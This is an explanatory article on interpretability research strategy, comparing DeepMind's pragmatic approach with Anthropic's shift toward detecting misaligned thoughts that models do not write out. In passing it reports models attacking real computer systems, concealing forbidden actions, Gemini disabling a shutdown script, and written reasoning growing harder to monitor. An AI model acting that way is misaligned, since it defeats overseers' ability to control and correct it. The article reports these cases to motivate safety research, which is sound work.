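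*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves some room for basic science. The team disagrees about how much, but accepts that part of the field should pursue it and that reverse engineering should remain one of several bets. For the team's own exploratory projects, the paper recommends following curiosity for about two weeks, then testing whether the insight predicts anything that can be stated without interpretability terms. Many of the best-understood circuits come from toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, but the paper asks for a stronger justification for studying these because the findings may not generalise.

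Some readers objected to this reasoning in the comments on the post. One argued that choosing work by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the present risks.

Anthropic's team announced its change a year later, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons for the change concern new needs. Anthropic and others worry that as models do more of their thinking internally, problems will become harder to catch by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,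 and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another need is to explain why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions.

The team therefore concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its basic science now covers how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and how training generalises. Answering these questions doesn't require a list of every component.

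The two teams disagree somewhat about how much simple methods can do. DeepMind's researchers describe how Gemini sometimes disabled a shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarifying the prompt fixed the problem without examining the model's internals. Lindsey worries that such reasoning will become less informative, which would make internal methods more valuable even if they explain only part of a model.

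If Cammarata is right, two of the obstacles on DeepMind's list become smaller, because researchers would not need to disentangle neurons or rely on a dictionary that reconstructs them imperfectly. Self-repair and the difficulty of following an agent through thousands of steps would remain, so a laboratory could accept that most neurons are readable and still decide not to read them all.
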